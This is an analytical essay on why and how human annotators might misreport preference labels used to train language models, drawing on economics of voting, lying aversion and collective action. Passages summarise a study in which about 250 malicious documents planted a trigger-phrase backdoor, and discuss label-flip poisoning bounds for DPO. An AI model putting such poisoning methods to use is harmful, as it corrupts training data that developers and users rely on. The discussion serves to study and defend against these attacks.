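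Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, tried to find out by paying for correct answers. In their first experiment, a control group answered questions without an incentive, while others entered a raffle for an Amazon gift card, with better odds for each correct answer (Marginal Revolution, *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay*, 2013). The incentive reduced the gap between the parties' answers by about 55%. In a second experiment, paying for correct answers reduced the gap by 60%, and paying some participants for answering "don't know" as well reduced it by 80% in total.

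The extra payment for "don't know" works because a reward for correct answers doesn't stop people from cheering for their party when they are unsure of the answer, as Bullock and colleagues explain in a passage that Econlib (2013) quotes. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a correct one pays 20 cents, and a participant gets four cents' worth of satisfaction from the answer that flatters her party. If she is 90% sure that this answer is wrong, it is worth six cents to her, two in expected pay and four in satisfaction. The other answer is worth 18 cents, so she gives that one. If she thinks both are equally likely to be correct, each brings ten cents in expected pay, and the satisfaction raises the value of her party's answer to 14 cents, so she chooses it. She would say "don't know" instead if that paid 15 cents.

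Annotators face many close calls. When two answers seem about equally helpful, an annotator can favour the one that suits her politics without expecting to lose any pay, even if the developer rewards accuracy. A tie option, which Chatbot Arena has and HelpSteer3 lacked, gives her an honest alternative, but she has no particular reason to use it unless doing so also pays.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, ran similar tests on questions about the state of the economy in two nationally representative surveys. They offered some respondents money for correct answers and showed others an on-screen appeal to be accurate. In an earlier draft, Prior and Sood reported that each treatment cut partisan differences by about half. They concluded that many partisans treat factual questions about the economy as requests for an opinion unless motivated to do otherwise.

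That conclusion makes Beth's label harder to classify. She may have read "Which recipe has clearer instructions?" as asking which recipe she approves of, and answered honestly. Her label still differs from her honest answer to the question she was asked and misleads the developer, but a clearer instruction might be enough to correct it.

The effect of the appeal also makes it difficult to put a price on e. A small payment removed half of the gap, and the appeal removed about as much without paying anything. Money may therefore work partly because respondents take it as a sign that the researchers want a serious answer. If so, the payment's effect does not show that the pleasure of cheering was worth very little to many people.

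Researchers also disagree about how to interpret answers given with and without payment. Bullock and colleagues conclude that the gulf in factual beliefs may be "more illusory than real". The gap that remains when respondents are paid for accuracy could come from people who sincerely believe different things, perhaps because they follow different news, or from people who value party loyalty more than the payment. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a review of this research, notes that people often construct survey answers on the spot. A respondent who has never thought about the unemployment rate has no settled belief to conceal and may guess based on her party.

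Payment can also hide sincere disagreement. Someone who distrusts the government's unemployment figures may still report the official number because she expects the researchers to pay for it. Likewise, an annotator paid for matching a reference label could give the label she thinks the developer wants, so her labels would match the reference more often without being more honest.

### Attitudes that show up in labels

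Annotators' own views can influence their labels a good deal. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues asked people to rate how toxic online posts were. More conservative annotators, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate posts written in African American English as toxic. The annotators rated single posts rather than comparing two chatbot answers, but such views may well affect those comparisons too.

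This kind of correlation between attitudes and ratings doesn't reveal deliberate misreporting, because three different kinds of annotator would produce it. One sees nothing wrong with an insult and honestly rates it as harmless. Another recognizes the insult but calls it harmless to show what she thinks of political correctness. A third also recognizes it but calls it harmless to make a content filter more permissive.

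The survey experiments suggest a way to tell these annotators apart. A researcher could give some of them a reward or a reminder to be accurate and check whether the link between their attitudes and labels weakens. But Bullock and colleagues asked about facts with an official answer, whereas nobody can look up how offensive an insult is. The test would therefore work best on pairs in which one answer contains a checkable error. For example, annotators could judge which of two summaries of a politician's voting record is more accurate. If the politician's supporters chose the flattering but wrong summary less often when rewarded for accuracy, some of them probably already knew the right answer.

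To separate expression from manipulation, the researcher could tell some annotators that a company would train a model on their labels and tell others that nobody would. Clara would lie only in the first group, while Beth would lie in both. This would require the researcher to tell the truth and the annotators to believe it.

### Dislike of lying

For many annotators, e is negative, because giving a false answer makes them uncomfortable. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 studies that measured how often people lie for money. In a typical study, a participant rolls a die in private and reports the number, and her pay depends on her report. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but the reports of a large group should average 3.5 if everyone is honest.

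On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. For example, if participants earned $1 for each point they reported on a die roll, they would average $3.50 by reporting honestly and $6 by always reporting a six. This result would correspond to average earnings of about $4.13. Larger stakes made little difference.

If annotators dislike lying as much as these participants did, that dislike strongly protects against small temptations. Someone who gives up a dollar or two to avoid misreporting a die roll won't lie about a recipe for one cent. Her dislike of lying could outweigh δB even without a pay gap.

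But a die shows a definite number, so anyone who reports a different one knows she is lying. An annotator who finds the beef recipe slightly clearer can persuade herself that the lentil recipe is just as clear, especially since many people's honest choices change within a few days. Beth might not even see her label as a lie. If she thinks endorsing meat would be the real dishonesty, wanting to be honest gives her a reason to choose the false label.

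Economists have also studied a much weaker preference for honesty. In *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen (2012) call a person partially honest if she lies when that would get her an even slightly better outcome, and otherwise tells the truth. They show that, with at least three participants, even one such person is enough for a planner to implement almost any reasonable rule for choosing an outcome. The planner can design a procedure whose every equilibrium gives a result that the rule selects from the participants' true preferences. The rule need only accept any option that everyone, except perhaps one person, likes best. In this theory, however, the participants know one another's preferences and report on them, which annotators generally can't do.

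Partial honesty still helps when a false label has no effect. If a developer rounded label counts using the method of Nguyen and colleagues, partial honesty would incline an annotator who knew that her lie changed nothing to give the true label.

Even when a false label would have only a tiny effect, an annotator paid a flat rate will stay honest only if she dislikes lying at least as much as she values that effect.

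An annotator's own estimate of her influence also matters. In the experiment in *Why Do Committees Work?*, committee members received private information, exchanged messages and then voted. Their messages were truthful, but when voting they strikingly overestimated their chance of being decisive. An annotator who overestimates her influence in the same way needs a stronger dislike of lying to stay honest.

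## Groups of annotators who act together

An annotator who wouldn't find it worthwhile to lie alone might still join a plan in which a thousand people lie together. Suppose a developer trains on 10,000 labels of equal influence, and an annotator values the whole change in policy, from always beef to always lentils, at $1,000. One false label moves the policy one ten-thousandth of the way, which is worth ten cents to her. If lying costs her 50 cents in lost pay and effort, she labels honestly on her own.

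A thousand false labels would move the policy a tenth of the way. They could come from one person with many accounts, a group that agreed on a plan, or like-minded people who have never communicated. The policy would move equally far in each case, but the reasons for lying would differ.

One person who controls 1,000 labels gains $100 by falsifying them all, but the lies cost her $500. The gain is still ten cents a label, so she has no more reason to lie than someone with a single label.

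If 1,000 people each give one false label, each person gains $100. Together they gain $100,000 at a total cost of $500. Each label is worth $100 to the group because it brings every member ten cents.

Like-minded strangers would also gain $100 each if they all lied. But each controls only her own label, which is worth ten cents to her, and lying costs 50 cents, so they all stay honest. If lying cost five cents, they would all lie, and the policy would move as far as if they had planned it.

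| Who gives the false labels | Gain to each person | Value of one false label to whoever decides on it |
|---|---|---|
| One person with one label | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| One person with 1,000 labels | $100 | $0.10 |
| 1,000 people with an agreed plan | $100 | $100 |
| 1,000 like-minded strangers, if all lie | $100 | $0.10 |

Having many annotators therefore doesn't make lying worthwhile by itself, but an agreement among them can, because it pools their stakes. A false label costs 50 cents and is worth 60 cents to six people together, so a small group is enough. Coordination can also help by carrying the labels across a threshold that no single label could cross, or by spreading a fixed cost over many labels. One person with many accounts has both these advantages but only her own stake.

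### Thresholds and fixed costs

Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 annotators honestly favour the beef recipe. With β at 0.001, the trained policy behaves almost like a majority vote. Flipping 500 beef labels leaves beef ahead by 5,500 to 4,500 and has almost no effect on the policy. Flipping 1,010 puts lentils ahead by 5,010 to 4,990, and the policy then recommends lentils 98% of the time. One person who controlled those 1,010 labels would spend $505 to gain about $980, so she would lie even if she had no one to pool stakes with.

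A developer who collects several labels for each pair also creates thresholds. Suppose she assigns five random annotators to every pair and keeps the majority answer, and all the honest annotators agree. Random assignment then protects the data very well against small groups but much less well against large ones. A group that makes up 1% of the annotators has a majority on about one pair in 100,000, a group of 10% on about one in 120, and a group of 30% on about one in six.

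Rounding label counts, as in the method of Nguyen and colleagues, has a similar weakness. If the grid points are 100 apart, a single extra label rarely changes the rounded count, but 100 extra labels for the same answer always change it.

The main fixed cost is working out which false label would help. If this takes two hours at $28 an hour, it costs $56, or less than six cents per label when spread over 1,000 labels, whether they come from 1,000 people or one. However, a group has to find its members and get them to agree on a goal, and a person with many accounts has to qualify for the work with each account.

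### Free riding inside the group

Even a plan that benefits every member can fail. Suppose 999 of the group's 1,000 members lie as agreed. If the last member lies too, she gains $100 and pays 50 cents, which leaves her with $99.50. If she labels honestly, she still gains $99.90 from the others' lies and pays nothing. She is 40 cents better off breaking the agreement, and so is every other member. If they all reason this way, nobody lies and the group gains nothing.

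Economists call this free riding, and Olson (1965) built a general theory on it in *The Logic of Collective Action*. He argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group won't act on their common interest unless someone coerces them or offers a separate reward to those who help, even if they all agree on the goal and how to reach it. Social scientists had often assumed that groups would act on their common interests just as individuals act on their own.

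Olson's conclusion applies only partly to small groups. Their members may make some effort voluntarily, but usually less than would be best for the group, and he describes a surprising tendency for members with small stakes to exploit those with large ones. For example, suppose one member of a group of ten has a stake of $10,000 and the other nine have stakes of $1,000 each. A false label is worth $1 to her, ten cents to each of the others and $1.90 to the whole group. If each lie costs her 50 cents, she lies and the others benefit at no cost. If each lie costs her $1.50, she doesn't lie, although the group would still gain if she did.

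Olson argues that large pressure groups survive because of separate rewards. People join for an organization's other activities, and its political power is a by-product. An online fan club could try to use its members' loyalty in the same way, but a reward for lying works only if the club can withhold it from members who label honestly.

Free riding protects a developer only when a lie costs an annotator more than she gains from it. If pay is flat and someone else has already worked out the plan, a lie may cost her less than ten cents, in which case a selfish member has no reason to break the agreement. A pay gap can give her a reason again, though the group may try to make up for members' lost pay.

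The protection also depends on members being selfish. Suppose a member cares 1/250 as much about another member's dollar as about her own. Her label is then worth about 50 cents to her, ten cents for her own gain and 40 cents for the gains of the other 999 members. If she cares slightly more about them than that, she will lie without any agreement. A member who cares only about her own gain will also lie if doing so gives her more than 40 cents' worth of expressive benefit. Olson thought his theory was not particularly useful for studying philanthropic and religious organizations, and people who lie for the sake of animals may be more like members of those organizations than members of a cartel.

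### Doing one's part

Voters face the same problem, since all of a party's supporters enjoy its victory whether or not they voted. The economist John Harsanyi proposed that some people vote as rule-utilitarians, who follow the rule that would bring the greatest total benefit if everyone followed it.

Coate and Conlin (2002), in *Voter Turnout*, describe his example, in which a policy that would benefit society needs a fixed number of votes to pass and voting is equally burdensome for every citizen. If nobody votes, the policy fails, and if everybody votes, many waste their time. Under the best rule, each citizen therefore votes with a probability between zero and one.

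A rule of this kind can make strangers act as if they had a shared plan. Suppose 1,000 vegetarian annotators know that 400 false labels are enough to change which of two models a company releases. If each of them lies with a probability of 45%, they will almost certainly supply at least 400 lies, and more than half of them will avoid the cost of lying. They don't have to communicate, but they do have to know roughly how many of them there are and which outcome they all want. If each false label instead changes the policy slightly, every lie contributes, so the group does best if every member lies whenever it costs her less than $100.

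In *A Theory of Participation in Elections*, a 2002 working paper published in a journal in 2006, Feddersen and Sandroni found a gap in Harsanyi's account. If everyone agrees on which candidate is better, one vote is enough to elect her, so under the best rule nearly everybody stays at home. In an earlier example, Harsanyi had avoided this by assuming that a fixed share of voters backs the worse candidate, without explaining why. With preference labels, a group that wants to change the policy faces opposition because the other annotators are answering the developer's question honestly, and the group has to outweigh them.

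Feddersen and Sandroni instead divide the electorate into two opposing camps. No single vote decides the election, but some citizens get satisfaction from doing their part for their camp, which may mean staying at home if voting would be burdensome for them. The model predicts higher turnout in the smaller camp, although the larger camp still wins more often than not. As the smaller camp shrinks towards nothing, turnout falls towards zero.

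Coate and Conlin tested a similar theory on Texas referenda about the sale of alcohol. They assumed that each voter follows the rule that is best for her own side rather than for society. These referenda suit this test because voters face nearly the same question everywhere and usually vote on it separately from other elections. Turnout ranged from less than 10% of adults to more than 75%.

In data from 363 jurisdictions, the model explained 54% of the variation in turnout for the proposals and 49% of the variation in turnout against them. It fitted the data significantly better than two simpler models. In one, people are more likely to vote the more strongly they feel, as the expressive theory suggests. In the other, they are more likely to vote when they expect many fellow citizens to agree with them. The published version, *A Group Rule–Utilitarian Approach to Voter Turnout* (Coate and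 Conlin, 2004), adds that turnout varied with the circumstances of each referendum broadly as the theory predicts.

The estimates imply that people do more for their side than self-interest would justify. If voting costs $15 on average, the typical supporter gains $7.22 when the proposal passes, but she will vote even if it costs her up to about $9.30. At that cost, she would lose money even if her vote were certain to decide the result. Such loyalty doesn't always serve the public, since in 49 of the 159 referenda that passed in jurisdictions with these estimates, the opponents lost more than the supporters gained.

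A model of purely instrumental voters did worse. In *The Performance of the Pivotal-Voter Model in Small-Scale Elections*, Coate, Conlin and Moro (2008) assumed that people vote only for the chance of deciding the result, which is more plausible in a small town than in a national election. Their model predicted turnout fairly well but predicted closer results than occurred, and a simple model of expressive voting outperformed it.

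There is good evidence that people vote as though they were helping their side, but it doesn't establish why. Coate and Conlin acknowledge that their data can't distinguish between people acting from a private sense of duty and a group deciding together which members should vote. Altruism is another possibility. *Altruism and Voting* (2012) assumes that some voters weigh the trouble of voting against the expected benefit of their vote to society. If voters are similar enough in certain respects, this model makes essentially the same predictions for large elections as Feddersen and Sandroni's.

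Turnout data are also a weak guide to how many people would lie for a group. Many citizens consider voting a duty, so by voting they can do their part for a party and be good citizens at the same time. But an annotator who does her part for a group of manipulators has to deceive the people who asked for her opinion, and most people dislike lying.

### Pressure from other members

People may also do their part because others will think badly of them if they don't. Levine and Mattozzi (2020), in *Voter Turnout with Peer Punishment*, describe a letter that Ted Cruz's campaign sent to likely supporters for the 2016 Iowa caucuses. The letter showed scores for their own past turnout and their neighbours', and warned that many of those neighbours would see their score too. Levine and Mattozzi also cite field evidence that pressure from the household or neighbours raises turnout significantly.

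In their model, a party expects members to vote unless voting would be too great a burden, and it punishes those who stay home without a good excuse by disapproving of them. The party can see who voted but can't be sure which absent members had a good excuse. Suppose voting costs a member $5, and the party catches half of those who stay home without an excuse. To make her vote, the disapproval must feel as bad as losing $10. One drawback is that some members with good excuses will be punished too.

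When excuses for not voting are hard to check, a small party can gain an advantage over a large one, because it has fewer absent members to punish for the same number of votes. Making voting more convenient can also reduce turnout if it makes voters harder to observe. Levine and Mattozzi consider this consistent with evidence on postal voting in Switzerland.

A neighbour can see whether someone goes to the polls, but usually only the developer sees which label an annotator chose. If the group can't tell which members lied, the threat of disapproval gives nobody a reason to lie.

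Punishing someone also takes effort and can end a friendship, so each member would rather leave it to the others. Levine and Mattozzi assume that members lose nothing by punishing others. They admit that without this assumption, the question of why people vote becomes why they punish those who don't. One person with many accounts has neither problem, because she has no one else to leave the work to.

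### How many false labels a group needs

The number of annotators who must act together to change an outcome depends mainly on whether the outcome is discrete. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rui Min and colleagues, which found that a few hundred added votes can change the top of Chatbot Arena's ranking. The study used about 1.7 million votes, so a few hundred is roughly 0.02%. First place is a threshold here too, as it was in the smaller batch where two votes decided it.

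Moving a whole policy a fixed distance takes a number of labels that grows with the dataset. Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound for direct preference optimization with log-linear policies. At the policy that the group wants, the honest labels still pull the weights back towards the policy that fits them best. Each flipped label can offset a pull of at most 2β, so the group must flip at least

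(total pull of the honest labels at the desired policy) / 2β

labels. The pull is the gradient of the loss, which adds up over all the labels. Ten times as many honest labels in the same proportions therefore pull about ten times as hard. In the recipe example, turning a 60–40 split for beef into a 60–40 split for lentils takes 2,000 flips among 10,000 labels and 20,000 among 100,000.

The bound is only a minimum. A group may need many more flips, or no set of flips may produce the policy it wants, because each flip pushes only along the difference between two answers already in the data. The result is similar when a group adds new comparisons. According to Yang and colleagues, Nika and colleagues (2025) found that the number a group must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

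The proportion of flipped labels also matters when a developer defends the data. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies a training rule that drops the K comparisons whose labels could have the largest effect if flipped. If a group flips up to K of N labels, its remaining effect on the gradient is at most K/(N − K) times the largest effect that flipping any one of the kept labels could have. That factor is about 1% for 100 flips among 10,000 labels and for 1,000 among 100,000. The rule drops comparisons without checking whether their labels are false, so it also discards honest ones and can shift the policy even when nobody has lied.

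A result from October 2025 seems to conflict with this. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in language models of very different sizes. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, took about as many documents as the smallest, despite having trained on more than 20 times as much text. If the same were true of preference labels, a large dataset would offer little protection against even a modest group of annotators.

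This finding may not carry over to preference labels. The models produced gibberish only after a particular phrase, and the rest of the training text contained almost nothing relevant to that phrase, so adding more text didn't dilute the malicious documents. A group of annotators who want more vegetarian recipes faces honest labels on the same question, and the number of those labels grows with the dataset. An annotator also has less control than someone who writes a malicious document, because she can only choose between two answers that the developer gives her. The finding is still a warning for subjects with few honest labels, where a group may face little opposition even if the whole dataset is large.

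### Collective action by people who supply data

Groups may change their data on purpose without malice, as when workers or users want better treatment from a platform. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Moritz Hardt and colleagues (2023) studied how large such a group must be to influence what a company's model learns. They model the group as a share of the people whose data the company trains on, with members changing their data according to a common strategy. In more than two thousand training runs on freelancers' résumés, even very small groups gained significant control over what the model learned.

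The share a collective needs depends on how much of other people's data addresses the same question and how strongly that data favors the opposite answer. A tiny collective can succeed when almost none of it addresses the question, which fits the result with 250 documents, but a collective has to overcome the majority's whole lead when all of it does.

In the recipe example, suppose 1,667 of the 10,000 annotators agree to choose lentils, and their honest opinions are split 60–40 for beef, like everyone else's. The other 8,333 give beef 5,000 labels and lentils 3,333, so the collective's labels bring lentils up to a tie. When β is close to zero, one sixth of the annotators is therefore just enough to erase beef's lead. Only about 1,000 of them have to lie, because the rest honestly prefer lentils.

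Later work found that small groups can have strong effects on music recommendations. Joachim Baumann and Celestine Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated fans who promote a song by adding it to their playlists. Fans who controlled less than 0.01% of the training data could get the song up to 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in the data. A little-known song, like a rare phrase, appears in little other data, so a few additions can have a large effect.

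These results describe what a collective can do once its members follow the plan. *Decline Now* (2024), by Dorothee Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, examines whether members would want to follow it. It models a campaign in which delivery drivers refused badly paid orders on DoorDash so that the platform would offer more. In the model, the campaign always raises the drivers' average earnings, but joining it benefits a driver only if there aren't many more drivers than orders. Otherwise, drivers who keep accepting orders do better than those who refuse. Free riding may be a weaker obstacle for annotators, because an annotator at flat pay loses no wages by following a plan, while a driver who joins loses orders.

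## Labels and annotators that carry extra weight

A group needs many false labels when each one has only a small share of the influence. Some labels have a much larger share. A label's weight, w, is its effect relative to that of an average label in the same data. Among n labels, one of weight w moves the policy about w/n of the way, so an annotator misreports if and only if

wB/n + e > g + c.

Suppose a developer trains on a million labels, and an annotator who gets no expressive benefit values the whole change in policy at $10,000. If lying costs her three cents, she labels honestly when her label has average weight, because it is worth only one cent to her, but she lies when it has weight 500, because it is then worth $5. Since weights always average one, making some labels count more gives most annotators less reason to manipulate and a few annotators much more.

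The few annotators whose labels carry extra weight also have to know that they do. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic once they understand how the developer combines their reports.

### Trusted annotators and thinly labelled subjects

A developer can deliberately count some people's labels more than others'. If a doctor and four laypeople judge the same medical answer, and the doctor's label counts six times as much as each layperson's, she has 60% of the total weight and outvotes the other four combined.

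Statistical models can have a similar effect less visibly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind preference training, describes models that give each annotator a consistency parameter, which is higher for people whose choices follow the common reward more closely. In such a model, flipping a label pushes on the reward gap in proportion to the annotator's parameter.

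A label also has extra weight when few other labels cover the same question. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined MultiPref, which has four annotations for each of 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five for each of 12,000. Suppose three of four annotators prefer a beef recipe to a lentil one, and one of those three switches to lentil. If no other labels affected this pair, a policy with β = 1 and even starting odds would recommend beef 50% of the time instead of 75%. In practice, labels on similar pairs also affect the scores, so a label's weight depends on how many labels cover the whole subject.

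A label in a minority language can carry extra weight if the language has few labels for its number of users. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset that volunteers wrote and rated in 35 languages, most of it in English and Spanish. In the earlier example of a million labels and 1.2 billion users, each label accounts for 1,200 users. A language with 1,000 labels and 1.2 million users has the same ratio, so an annotator who cares about all users equally gains nothing by switching to it. If the language has only 50 labels, each accounts for 24,000 users, and her label has 20 times the usual effect on people unless what the model learns from English labels carries over and dilutes it.

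Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the results of standard reward fitting can also change considerably when a developer adds a near-duplicate of an existing answer. The usual fit ranks answers by their average win rate against the others. Suppose people prefer beef to lentils 60% of the time, split evenly between beef and fish, and prefer lentils to fish 65% of the time. Beef has an average win rate of 55% and lentils 52.5%. If the developer adds a second, almost identical fish recipe, beef drops to 53.3% and lentils rise to 56.7%, so lentils now rank first even though no one's preferences have changed.

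Procaccia and his co-authors propose a weighted fit in which near-duplicates share their weight, so that no one can gain influence by flooding the data with copies. But labels about unusual answers then carry more weight, and an annotator who writes her own prompts may be able to steer towards such answers.

### When a few people supply most of the labels

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic recruited workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and found that roughly 20 of them produced about 80% of the data. The paper's datasets contain about 162,000 comparisons. If the same concentration held throughout, these workers supplied an average of about 6,500 comparisons each, or 4% of the total.

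The researchers gave all comparisons equal weight, so a single label from a prolific worker had no extra influence. If she had a $10,000 stake, each of her labels would have been worth about six cents to her, but all of them together would have been worth $400. If she had spent two hours working out which false labels would help, at $28 an hour, this would have added less than a cent to the cost of each false label. About 13 average members of this core group of prolific workers would have supplied more than half of the data. Anthropic invited its selected workers to a shared Slack channel, where they could easily have met.

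False labels would also have been hard to notice. Each worker chose between the model's answers in her own conversations. Anthropic judged workers mainly by the quality of their writing and did not filter them by how often their labels agreed with anyone else's. In a later check, the researchers' choices matched the workers' only about 63% of the time. None of this is evidence that anyone manipulated the data.

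In other projects, the share of work done by each annotator varies widely. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), so each did about 2.5% of the work on average. OpenAssistant had more than 13,500 volunteers, but Kilcher and colleagues report that a small number of "power users" did a significant share of the work, and that some may have used automated tools. The site encouraged heavy use with points and leaderboards. In *Hotter and Colder* (2025), 170 people labelled the sentiment of Icelandic blog comments. They gave an average of 113.7 annotations each, but the median was only 27.5.

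Contributions to Meta's Community Alignment dataset were spread much more evenly across annotators. According to Zhang and colleagues, the most active annotator completed 249 conversations, compared with a median of 26. Assuming the typical number of comparisons per conversation, that annotator contributed about 0.3% of the dataset.

A developer can reduce the influence of prolific annotators by averaging each person's labels before combining the averages. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) does this in one of its summaries, weighting each of an annotator's k cases by 1/k. The result differed from the ordinary average by less than one point in every category. Used in training, however, this rule would shift influence to people who label very little. Someone who gave one label would have as much influence as someone who gave 6,500, so a manipulator would do best to open many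 accounts and label one pair with each.

### Reports without a fixed scale

An annotator can exaggerate more when she reports a number than when she picks between two answers, because the number can be as large as she likes and a large exaggeration is as easy to type as a small one. Suppose 10,000 annotators report how long they would like answers to be, and the developer uses the mean. One annotator can raise the mean by 100 words by overstating her preferred length by a million words.

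A bounded rating scale limits how much one annotator can shift an average. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) mentions users who give a rating of 0 or 10 to pull an average towards their true opinion. An annotator whose honest rating is 7 can add at most three points this way, which raises the average of 10,000 ratings by 0.0003.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* limited exaggeration further. Workers could say how strongly they preferred an answer, but the researchers used this only to discard comparisons with the weakest possible preference. A worker with that weakest preference could still get her label counted by reporting a slightly stronger one.

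An unbounded scale can return when a developer fits a separate reward function to each annotator's labels and sums the functions. An annotator who chooses very consistently then appears to care very strongly. Kleine Buening and colleagues use such an example to show that one method of this type isn't strategyproof.

Two annotators, Dana and Eve, have to share one policy. Dana cares only about how detailed an answer is, and Eve only about how funny it is. With features listed as (detail, humour), Dana's true values are (1, 0) and Eve's are (0, 1). Answer a has features (1/2, 1/2), and answer b has (3/4, 0). An answer's value to each annotator is the sum of its features, each multiplied by her value for that feature. The developer picks the answer with the highest total across both annotators.

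| | Answer a | Answer b |
|---|---|---|
| True value to Dana | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| True value to Eve | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 3/4 |
| Value to Dana if she reports (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total if Dana reports (1, −1) | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If both are honest, the developer picks a. If Dana pretends to dislike humour as much as she likes detail, he picks b. Her true benefit rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and Eve's falls from 1/2 to 0.

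Dana can misreport her preferences through her choices alone, without writing down any numbers. When two answers are equally detailed, she has no honest preference and would normally choose at random, but now she tends to choose the less funny one. Claiming a dislike of humour more than half as strong as her liking for detail is enough to make answer a lose. Eve could make answer a win again by claiming to care more than one and a half times as much about humour as she does, but Dana could then exaggerate further.

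Dana can also manipulate a rule that protects the worst-off annotator. Suppose Eve values detail and humour equally, at 1/2 each, and the developer picks the answer whose lowest value to either annotator is highest. Answer a is worth 1/2 to both, while b is worth 3/4 to Dana and 3/8 to Eve, so the developer picks a if both report honestly. If Dana again reports (1, −1), a appears to be worth 0 to her, so the developer picks b, whose lowest value is 3/8.

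### One strategic annotator among many

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, one strategic annotator among k can destroy almost all the benefit of the trained policy. In their construction, applied here to 101 annotators, Dana cares only about humour and the other 100 care only about clarity, each with a strength of 1. Answer a has a clarity of almost 1 and no humour. Answer b has no clarity, a humour of 0.01, and plenty of a third feature, such as bullet points, that nobody cares about.

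Answer a is worth almost 100 to the annotators in total, and b is worth 0.01, all of it to Dana. But the method allows reported values of up to 100. If Dana claims to value bullet points at 100, her report slightly outweighs everyone else's combined. The developer then picks b, so Dana gains 0.01 and the others together lose almost 100.

This depends on how the method turns labels into values. The method fits each annotator's unlimited set of labels separately and assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features. By always choosing the answer with more bullet points, Dana can make her fitted value as large as the method allows. It also depends on the others' honest values being small compared with that maximum. If the developer capped every value at 1, Dana would add at most 1 to the total for b.

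Pooling all the labels would protect the others too. In the Bradley-Terry model, each of the 100 would choose a over b 73% of the time, and an honest Dana would choose a about half the time. If everyone labels this pair equally often, a gets 72.9% of the pooled labels when Dana is honest and 72.4% when she always chooses b. Her influence is about one part in 101, as assumed in the argument from tiny influence.

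### Median rules and their price

An annotator gains nothing by exaggerating when the developer uses a median, as in the earlier example of preferred answer lengths. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose taking a median for each feature. The developer estimates a set of values from each annotator's labels and works out how far the true values might plausibly be from these estimates. He then finds the worst result for each policy across the plausible medians and chooses the policy whose worst result is best.

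If he knew each annotator's reported values exactly, nobody could gain by lying. But he has to estimate them from a limited number of labels, and an estimation error can turn a slight liking for a feature into an apparent dislike. A false report can sometimes help an annotator by offsetting such errors. With high probability, her gain is at most about

constant × κ × √(d/m),

ignoring logarithmic terms. Here d is the number of features, m is the number of pairs each annotator labels, and κ is larger when her pairs give poor information about the policies the developer might choose. Four times as many labels per annotator halve the bound. Adding annotators does not reduce it, so it doesn't depend on each person having a small share of the data.

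An annotator can't change κ if the developer chooses the pairs, but she may be able to if she writes her own prompts, as Anthropic's workers did. The bound also doesn't specify the constant, so a developer can't use it to work out whether the remaining gain is worth a cent or $10 to the annotator.

The median has a drawback even when everyone is honest, because it ignores how strongly people feel. If 51 annotators value jokes at 1 and 49 value them at −10, the mean is −4.39 but the median is 1, so the policy tells as many jokes as it can. For annotators drawn from one well-behaved population, this kind of error shrinks as their number grows. Estimation error tends to grow instead, because its bound is proportional to k/√m, where k is the number of annotators and m is the number of pairs each one labels. If the number of annotators doubles, each must label four times as many pairs to keep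 the bound the same, which is eight times as many labels in total.

A rule that prevents annotators from gaining by manipulation can reduce the total benefit to annotators far more. By the theorem based on Gibbard–Satterthwaite, such a rule may give k annotators only 1/k of the benefit of the best policy. Suppose each of ten annotators has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the others, and they all value the same compromise at 0.99. The compromise is worth 9.9 in total, but a rule that follows one fixed annotator picks her favourite, worth about 1 in total.

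The median method avoids this worst case on the assumption that training can adjust each feature independently, which isn't true in Dana and Eve's example. If the developer could set detail and humour separately, he could offer an answer with features (3/4, 1/2), which would give Dana everything she hoped to gain by lying without making Eve worse off. Real answers often involve trade-offs that the guarantee does not cover. For example, a very short answer can't also be very detailed.

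### Differential privacy as a cap on influence

Differential privacy was designed to keep published results from revealing any one person's data, but it also limits how much anyone can gain from a false report. A rule is differentially private if changing one person's report multiplies the probability of any set of outcomes by at most e^η. The developer chooses η, and smaller values give stronger guarantees. Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar showed in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007) that such a rule is approximately strategyproof. If all outcomes are worth between zero and B to an annotator, lying can gain her at most (e^η − 1)B in expectation, which is about ηB when η is small.

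With a stake of $10,000, the cap is about $100 for η = 0.01 and $1 for η = 0.0001. It holds whatever the other annotators report, including in near-ties, where a single label usually matters most.

Capping each label's influence requires some randomness in the choice. McSherry and Talwar's method picks each option with a probability that rises exponentially with its score. Suppose a developer uses it to choose between beef and lentils from 10,000 labels, with an appropriate scale for the scores. With η = 0.01, beef almost always wins if the labels split 60–40, but only 62% of the time if they split 5,050 to 4,950. With η = 0.0001, beef wins about 52.5% of the time even at 60–40, so the labels have little effect on the choice. A million labels with the same 60–40 split would make beef an almost certain winner again. A tight cap therefore adds much less randomness when the dataset is large.

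An answer's probability under the trained RLHF policy also rises exponentially with its score, but this does not make the policy differentially private. If 9,999 of 10,000 labels favour beef and one of those annotators switches to lentils, the odds of a lentil recipe double at β = 1.

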